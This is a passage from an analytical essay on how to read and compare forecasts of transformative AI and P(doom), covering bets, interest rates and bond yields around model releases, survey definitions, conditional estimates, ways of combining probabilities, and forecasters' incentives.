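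The calculation also assumes that the pessimist values the $100 at face value before the catastrophe. If she wants to spend it on AI safety research while there is still time, she might value each dollar now at $1.20. With interest at 5%, her break-even probability would then fall from 19% to 2%. If she instead has to set some of the money aside to guarantee repayment, and values each dollar at only 80 cents, her break-even probability would rise to 35%.

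Yudkowsky also wanted, partly as a joke, to exploit Caplan's luck by betting him that the world would end. Yudkowsky had recently lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, while Caplan had a perfect record. Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. An outsider can infer very little about either man's P(doom) from a bet with $100 at stake.

### Betting on growth

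Bets on what AI does to the economy avoid the worst of these problems, because the winner will probably be alive to collect. In August 2026, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% after inflation within a single year by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll staked $240,000 that it won't (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count.

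MacAskill's side breaks even if explosive growth has a probability of 60/(60 + 240) = 20%. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both cases. If the winners would be so rich after explosive growth that an extra dollar was worth only half as much to them, they would need

p × 240 × 0.5 = (1 − p) × 60, so p = 33%

Moll's side would also accept the bet at any probability below 33%, because it would lose money only when money mattered less. The same stakes could therefore reflect quite different beliefs.

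A bet can also be on a large change, whether good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by 2044. Karnofsky expected AI to have large effects but had not decided whether they would be good or bad. To win, he will have to persuade Caplan, who judges the result.

### The interest-rate argument

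Long-term government bonds are also loans, and the market for them is far larger than any bet between friends. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their prices can be used to forecast AI. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make lenders scarce and push up real interest rates. The simplest version of the argument is an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

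r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies over time. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which rises with impatience and the risk of death. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead within a year. Someone who borrows $10 for a year at no interest will repay only $5 on average, so she will keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%.

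At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. In a blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how much higher the rate should have been under various AI forecasts. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate |
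|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | +3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

The three economists concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. The argument is much weaker against moderate forecasts. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, and they thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more plausible explanations than AI. Changes of that size could easily hide an effect of 0.5 or 1.1 points. Rates also shift over decades. The underlying real rate in advanced economies fell from more than 7% in the early 1980s to between 0% and 1.2%, partly because of ageing populations and low productivity growth, according to research described by Brookings.

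Most published values of P(doom) would be even harder to detect in interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the bottom of Hubinger's range, is about 1.05% a year and should add roughly one percentage point to the ten-year rate. The XPT experts' 3% by 2100 should add about 0.04 points and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.005, a difference too small for bond traders to detect.

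### Evidence that growth and death move rates

Chow and colleagues tested the first half of the argument using surveys of professional forecasters and two measures of real rates, one from inflation-linked bonds and one from ordinary bonds in a sample from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in rates. Applying the result to 30% growth also means extrapolating far beyond the data.

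The evidence on how life expectancy affects saving and investment comes mostly from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but in these studies other people were still there to lend and borrow. There is little evidence on threats to everyone. The blog post cites Cold War studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the later paper describes a correlation between such fears and higher saving.

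Share prices are harder to interpret. Shares would become worthless if AI killed everyone, governments might seize the profits if it didn't, and the company that builds AGI may not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth could also lower share prices by raising interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits.

### Bond yields when new models appear

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates move when investors learn something about AI, rather than whether rates are high or low. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates in the same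 years.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this large by chance was 3.9% for a window of 15 days either side of a release and 13.2% for 30 days. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI moved earlier or later around each one. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, for which the two probabilities were 0.7% and 4%. The fall remained when they controlled for economic news and when they left out any single release, though it sometimes lost statistical significance when they left out two or three.

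Yields fell when AI seemed to be arriving sooner, which is the opposite of what the interest-rate argument would suggest. In a simple model like Chow and colleagues', the average release must have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. If the whole explanation were a lower chance of an extreme outcome, that chance would have fallen by 2.93 points over 30 releases. Investors must then have initially put the annual chance at 2.93% or more, or about 59% or more over 30 years, which is very hard to reconcile with a real rate of 1.6% in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

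Interest rates could fall if AI makes the owners of shares richer while workers, who are also saving in safe bonds, expect to become poorer. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a new paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting such AI would raise rates substantially, because people's wealth when it arrived would determine their share of the gains. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on who is expected to benefit, and how. Sumner does not find the assumptions about income in the models with falling rates plausible.

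Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the falling yields are bad news for growth. They and a co-author argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the price of insurance against a US default should then have changed around the time of the releases, and it mostly did not. The asset manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in yields to investors demanding less extra return for holding long-term bonds, which can happen without any change in their interest rate forecasts.

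The choice of releases also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in the opposite direction around the release of open models, which anyone can download. The four companies Andrews and Farboodi studied mostly keep their leading models closed, so the combined effect of all AI news may be smaller than the effect they found.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same fall in bond yields. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. When it appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The results are fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to news about AI, but they don't show what those investors expect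 AI to do.

### What a price leaves out

Interest rates cannot show whether investors expect transformative AI to go well or badly, since both expectations are supposed to raise them. In Chow and colleagues' calculation, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so two people with the same timeline and opposite views about extinction would expect almost the same bond prices.

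Comparing different bonds doesn't help measure the chance of extinction either. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one are both worthless if nobody is left to be paid, so the chance of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion and cancels out of their ratio. Andrews and Farboodi checked their results this way and found that the ratio changed around model releases, at least for long-term bonds, so a changing chance of extinction or extreme abundance cannot be the only reason yields moved.

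A price also reflects people's wealth, debts and need for safety, as well as their beliefs. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may own government bonds because she is about to retire. Even if everyone held the same beliefs, the price would give more weight to outcomes in which people are poor and money is more valuable to them. For the same reason, MacAskill's side might need a 33% chance of explosive growth to accept odds that imply 20%.

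### Is the market's disagreement evidence?

Chow and colleagues think forecasters with short timelines should take contrary market prices seriously. If long-term real interest rates ought to be three percentage points higher, they estimate that investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds, and people rarely pass up so much money. They also give examples of investors working out information that was not yet public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, for instance, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any definitive information was released. Halperin was still defending this view in an interview recorded in March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks rapid growth is quite possible eventually, but that investors do not expect it in the next five or ten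 years, or perhaps even twenty.

On the opposing view, investors could be wrong for a long time without anyone profiting from their mistake. Someone who bets that rates will rise makes money only if other investors come to agree with her before the AI arrives, and she may run out of funds first. If AI kills everyone suddenly, she never gets paid. Chow and colleagues reply that she could borrow now and spend the money, which would benefit her even if other investors never agreed with her. But few people can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate, for the same reason that few could get good terms on a bet that AI will cause a catastrophe. The examples of markets pricing in information correctly are also hand-picked, and they involve facts that somebody already knew.

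The claim that rates are too low for short timelines also depends on a model of what rates should be, and the error could be in the model instead of the timeline. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues list cases in which their argument fails for growth. For example, if AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, even the very rich may have good reasons to save.

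The weight of the disagreement depends on how likely interest rates were to respond. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years. Suppose also that, if the public evidence supports her forecast, there is a 60% chance that investors would have noticed and driven rates visibly higher. The chance of seeing low rates is then 40% if her forecast is sound and nearly 100% if it is not, so low rates reduce the odds that it is sound by a factor of about 2.5. If the chance that rates would respond is only 20%, because of the doubts about the model, the factor is 1.25. That is a reason for her to lengthen her timeline somewhat, but not to adopt the market's. Low rates are hardly any evidence against a forecast of 10% by 2043, or in a disagreement that is only about P(doom).

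Chow and colleagues would like investors to trade assets tied directly to growth, such as bonds whose payments depend on GDP. Using the prices of these assets to infer expected growth would avoid the dispute about whether growth raises or lowers interest rates. However, these bonds, like any others, would be worthless after human extinction.

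## Comparing estimates from different organisations

Comparing two forecasts requires knowing the event and deadline for each, and news reports often leave these out. In October 2026, the *State of AI Report* predicted AGI for 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers told the news site Cybernews that AGI already exists.

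These people may disagree about AI less than it seems, because they define AGI differently. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test: train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. The same AI could meet Cybernews's definition and fail Hassabis's test. The *State of AI Report* gives no definition, as Lee complains.

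### What to record

A fair comparison starts by writing down seven things about each estimate:

- the event, in the words the respondents saw
- the deadline, if there is one
- any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown in AI development
- whose view it is, and how the organisers chose those people
- the statistic, such as a median, a mean or a most likely year
- when the people answered
- whether the figure is a forecast, a target, a scenario or a recommendation

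Even a single publication can describe the same event in two ways. LEAP's experts answered a question about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report describes the milestone as AI that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Anyone who copied the footnote would record a harder milestone than the one in the question.

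Publication dates can also be misleading. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. Opinions can shift in less time. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

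The estimates also come from people with different backgrounds. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, of whom 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are the views of the six people who wrote the post.

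Some published dates are targets or parts of scenarios rather than forecasts. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 suggests that its managers think the date is achievable, but managers often set targets they expect to miss. A scenario's date is when something happens in one detailed story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the same story without action by the US and Chinese governments.

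### Current timelines

The table gives the latest figures as of mid-November 2026. Where it gives a year without a probability, the year is a median.

| Source | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Answered | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost; most of the panel must agree it exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | April–May 2026 | Forecast |
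| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a reading test and a school maths exam, and learns a video game | August 2028 | None | July 2026 | Forecast |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, exams in many subjects and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 | None | July 2026 | Forecast |
| AI Futures Project | "Superhuman AI researcher": a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Forecast |
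| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Forecast |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption (2023 wording) | December 2024 | Forecast |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 | None | December 2024 | Forecast |
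| Cybernews respondents | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists; 47% say now or within two years | None | October 2026 | Forecast |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029, no probability | None stated | October 2026 | Forecast |
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", undefined | 2027, no probability | None stated | October 2026 | Forecast |
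| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None stated | September 2026 | Target |

Ranking the estimates in this table by date would be meaningless because they refer to different events. Metaculus's harder question requires a robot that can build a model car, while LEAP's definition doesn't cover physical work. OpenAI and the AI Futures Project both focus on AI that does AI research, which could arrive before AI that can do all other jobs. Zvi's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's November report, lists other events people mean when they discuss timelines, including an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death.

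Comparing one person's forecasts over time needs the same care. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030. Free Press Journal reports that earlier in 2026 he gave a range of three to five years, and notes that other outlets give different figures. He clearly moved his date earlier, but the size of the change depends on which interview is the starting point.

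### Removing a condition from a date

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, but Metaculus's dates are not. To compare them, we need the year by which the LEAP experts thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, without that condition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. An unconditional probability is 80% of the conditional one, so it reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches

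0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%

The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Linear interpolation between these puts 62.5% at 2057 or 2058. If the chance of arrival is highest early in that period and then declines, the probability reaches 62.5% about a year sooner.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057–58 | 62.5% | 50% |
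| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The calculation treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's beliefs, but medians of separate answers need not be consistent with each other. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating an unconditional date for each panellist and publishing the median of those dates.

### Which gaps are real

The LEAP experts' converted date is about 15 years later than the AI Impacts respondents' 2042. The different milestones do not obviously explain this gap, because someone who applied both definitions consistently would expect LEAP's milestone sooner. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes plumbing and surgery.

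Other differences work in the opposite direction. AI Impacts asks when such machines will be feasible, while LEAP counts AGI only once it is on sale and most of its panel recognises it. AI Impacts also told respondents in 2023 to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The LEAP experts gave about a 25% chance of AGI by 2042, while the AI Impacts respondents gave 50%. The assumption could explain this whole difference only if forecasters saw about a 50% chance of a disruption preventing AGI by then.

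The remaining differences are the choice of respondents and the format of the question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities moved the forecast date by 17 years. A 15-year gap between two surveys with different formats is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagree about AI.

The forecasts from LEAP and the AI Futures Project are harder to reconcile. Lifland and colleagues at the project gave at least a 35% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. LEAP's milestone is easier, yet its experts gave it only a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but a slowdown would have to be 43% likely and last beyond 2039 to bring even 35% down to 20%. LEAP's experts also answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Some may have moved their dates earlier since,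 though probably not by enough to close the gap.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

Estimates of P(doom) vary in the same ways. In the table below, the figures for Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI come from *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The Nordic figures come from Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, which reports on the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's survey of 50 researchers and experts.

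| Source | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% | 2022 |
| XPT AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | Median 3% | 2022 |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics | AI causes extinction or a near-permanent collapse | 2100 | None | Median 0.12% | 2023 |
| Adversarial collaboration, concerned | AI causes extinction or a near-permanent collapse | 2100 | None | Median 20% | 2023 |
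| AI Impacts respondents | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | December 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None | Over 10% | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% | By October 2026 |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | September 2026 |
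| Nordic researchers | AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | None | From "low" to 60–80% | November 2026 |

Estimates can differ widely just because one defines the event more broadly. Both groups in the XPT thought AI was four or five times as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, so a gap of that size between two published figures could come entirely from their definitions.

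The meaning of "loss of control" is especially unclear. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An OpenAI employee quoted by Zvi finds the phrase confusing because some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others mean a milder, gradual disempowerment. Christiano's statement also has no number, so nobody can place it in the table without asking him for one.

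Estimates with different deadlines can sometimes be compared, because a person's probability of extinction by 2100 must be at least as high as their probability of extinction within ten years. Hubinger's "over 10%" is therefore more than three times the XPT experts' median for extinction by 2100, even without the risk after 2036. He has given no reason to extend his estimate at a constant rate, which would give 54% by 2100. He may think that most of the danger will come in the next ten years, as the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration did.

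Williams's 70% needs a conversion like LEAP's. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown. His unconditional estimate is then

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × (his estimate with regulation or a slowdown)

This is 35% if such measures would eliminate the danger, and 70% if they would make no difference. He may have an unconditional estimate, but readers cannot work it out from the published figure.

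Subtracting one conditional estimate from another would not show how much good regulation does. Governments are more likely to regulate AI after it has frightened them, so the futures with regulation may be ones in which AI was already unusually dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw in conditional forecasting, because people usually want to know what effect a policy would have.

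A person can give a low unconditional estimate of catastrophe and a high conditional one. A reader could agree completely with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and still have a P(doom) of 5%, if she thought governments would almost certainly prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI. One commenter on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, similarly argues that some optimistic survey respondents may be counting on future regulation, so their optimism is not an argument against regulating.

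The choice of statistic also affects the comparison. The AI Impacts respondents' mean is 18%, nearly double their median of 10%, because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. A journalist could truthfully report the median, the mean, or that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less. The quartiles are the most informative because they show how much the researchers disagree.

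### Risk ratings in words

AI companies often describe risk without numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for its Claude Opus 5 model and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. These two ratings are the easiest to compare. If Anthropic used the words in the same way both times, it judged the later model riskier, by an unknown amount.

Anthropic's ratings are much harder to compare with a P(doom). Official scales for turning words into probabilities disagree with one another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10%, and American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Neither scale was written for Anthropic's ratings, and neither helps much with the dispute about extinction, because the panel's range includes both 0.12% and 3% and the agencies' range includes neither. "Risk" may also cover both the severity of the harm and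 its probability. And a "very low" rating could mean that Anthropic has strong evidence of safety or only that it has little evidence of danger. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility would distinguish these two cases.

The ratings also cover one model at a time. Suppose that companies release 30 leading models over the next decade, and that each has an independent 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would call 0.35% low. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

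1 − 0.9965³⁰ ≈ 10%

Hubinger could accept his employer's ratings and still put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%. He could also think that today's models are nearly harmless and that the danger will come from a much more capable one.

A company could make its risk ratings comparable with those of other companies by publishing the probability range, outcome and period that each rating covers. Until companies do this, outsiders cannot tell whether one company's "low" means a lower risk than another's "moderate", but they can compare a company's ratings with its own earlier ones and with the evidence in the same document.

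### Combining two estimates

Even after matching the definitions, a reader may want a single number. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20% for the same event. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%. An alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so this gives

√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.0173

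and odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. The method is the equal-weight version of the logarithmic pooling that Lohn recommends for experts who share their evidence.

The arithmetic mean is right for a reader who thinks that one group has the correct probability and that each group is equally likely to be the one.

The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks that both groups are adjusting the same evidence up or down by some factor, and that the truth is probably in between. The odds at 1.7% are higher than the sceptics' odds by the same factor as they are lower than the concerned group's. If everyone then learns of an event that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, the reader can combine the forecasts and then update, or let each group update and then combine, and get the same result.

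| Method | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 53% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean depends on whether a reader updates on the news before or after averaging the estimates, unlike the geometric mean. Changing the weights answers this objection to the arithmetic mean. The concerned group thought such news more likely than the sceptics did, so the news is evidence that the concerned group was right. A reader who updates first should therefore give that group more weight. If she gives it 73.5%, as Bayes' rule requires, she gets 53% in either order.

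In geopolitical tournaments, researchers have improved on simple averages by averaging forecasters' log odds and then moving the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when each forecaster knows something the others don't. People who forecast AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, so the adjustment would probably make their combined estimate too extreme.

Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean can give one person too much influence. The most sceptical participant in the adversarial collaboration said 0.0001%. Combining that with the concerned group's 20% gives 0.05% by the geometric mean, about 34 times lower than with the sceptics' median. The arithmetic mean stays near 10%, but it would have doubled if the concerned group had said 40%. People asked for odds give much smaller numbers than people asked for percentages, so the geometric mean is risky when one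 estimate is tiny and nobody knows how firmly its author believes it.

There is a good case for not combining these two figures. The organisers recruited 11 people from each side, so giving the sides equal weight reflects the study's design rather than the state of expert opinion. If there had been 17 sceptics and five concerned participants, each giving their group's median, the arithmetic mean would have been 4.6%, a figure almost nobody in the study believed. A government would learn more by checking whether a policy makes sense at both 0.12% and 20%, and looking more closely at the dispute if it doesn't.

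Combining estimates is more reasonable when the organisers chose the group by a fixed rule and its members answered the same question at the same time. Averaging Williams's 70% with the XPT experts' 3% makes no sense, because the result would not apply to any particular event, deadline or condition.

### Incentives and selection

Everyone who publishes these numbers has some reason to lean one way. Heads of AI companies can attract investors and staff by saying that AGI is near. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Companies also have reasons to play down danger, because alarming statements invite regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express fear in private.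 International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him denying that the fear is a marketing stunt. Others make that accusation because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful.

Safety groups depend on public concern for attention and donations. The AI Futures Project's November post calls for a pause in AI development a few sentences after giving its forecast. People who join such groups were usually worried beforehand. Sceptics face similar pressures in the opposite direction. Those who have told readers for years that AI is overrated would find it embarrassing to change their minds, and businesses that regulation would hurt have a reason to promote these sceptics. Researchers who consider the whole subject silly rarely write about it, so the sceptics who publish may not be typical either.

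Forecasting organisations seem more neutral, but they depend on grants and on panellists willing to keep answering long questionnaires. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration and recommended many of the participants who were concerned about AI risk. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where predicting dramatic change was usually wrong.

People with an incentive to exaggerate do not necessarily do so. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders, who had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for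 Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though a ratio based on a few months' progress may not hold over several years.

Todd's results also have a selection problem, because he chose which forecasts to include and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a company's forecast because of its motives without also questioning his grades. Incentives are more useful for deciding what to check. Outsiders should measure a company's progress to check its claims, hostile reviewers should examine a safety group's model, and sceptics should say what result would change their minds.

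### What the comparison can establish

Some disputes turn out to be small once the forecasts are compared field by field. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If they mean 55% and he means 45%, an arrival in 2027 would favour their forecast over his by a factor of only 1.2. He also mentions that governments or companies might slow AI down. Their forecast assumes this won't happen, so they might not disagree at all.

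The dispute with people who expect slower progress is larger, and much of it comes from different data. The biggest single influence on the AI Futures forecast was METR's study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) explains how METR, after 11 weeks of research, estimated the speed of progress. It used an internal index that combines many tests into one score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 it has risen by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which gives

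1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

the acceleration that surprised the AI Futures Project. Both inputs are uncertain. With other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR got increases of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be an acceleration of only 1.08. If the 1.9 is right but AI is responsible for half of the extra speed, it would be 1.45.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion, using data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. He argues that real work is messier than benchmarks, and that the tasks AI can complete in it are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published the same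 kind of detail.

Naam and the AI Futures Project are therefore relying on different companies as well as different measures. Anthropic may be ahead, or its models' benchmark scores may be rising faster than their usefulness. If Anthropic published data on real tasks like OpenAI's, and its models improved as quickly on those tasks as on benchmarks, that would favour the AI Futures Project. Slower improvement on real tasks would favour Naam. Another rise of nearly 30 points in METR's index over a year would also support the fast forecasts, while a return to 15 points a year would remove much of the reason for November's revision.

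These observations could arrive within months, but until then the comparison cannot show which forecaster is more accurate. Being in the middle of the table doesn't make an estimate more likely to be right. The AI Impacts respondents' estimate of 2042 falls between the AI Futures Project's dates and LEAP's, but they gave it two years ago, for a different milestone, and might answer differently today.
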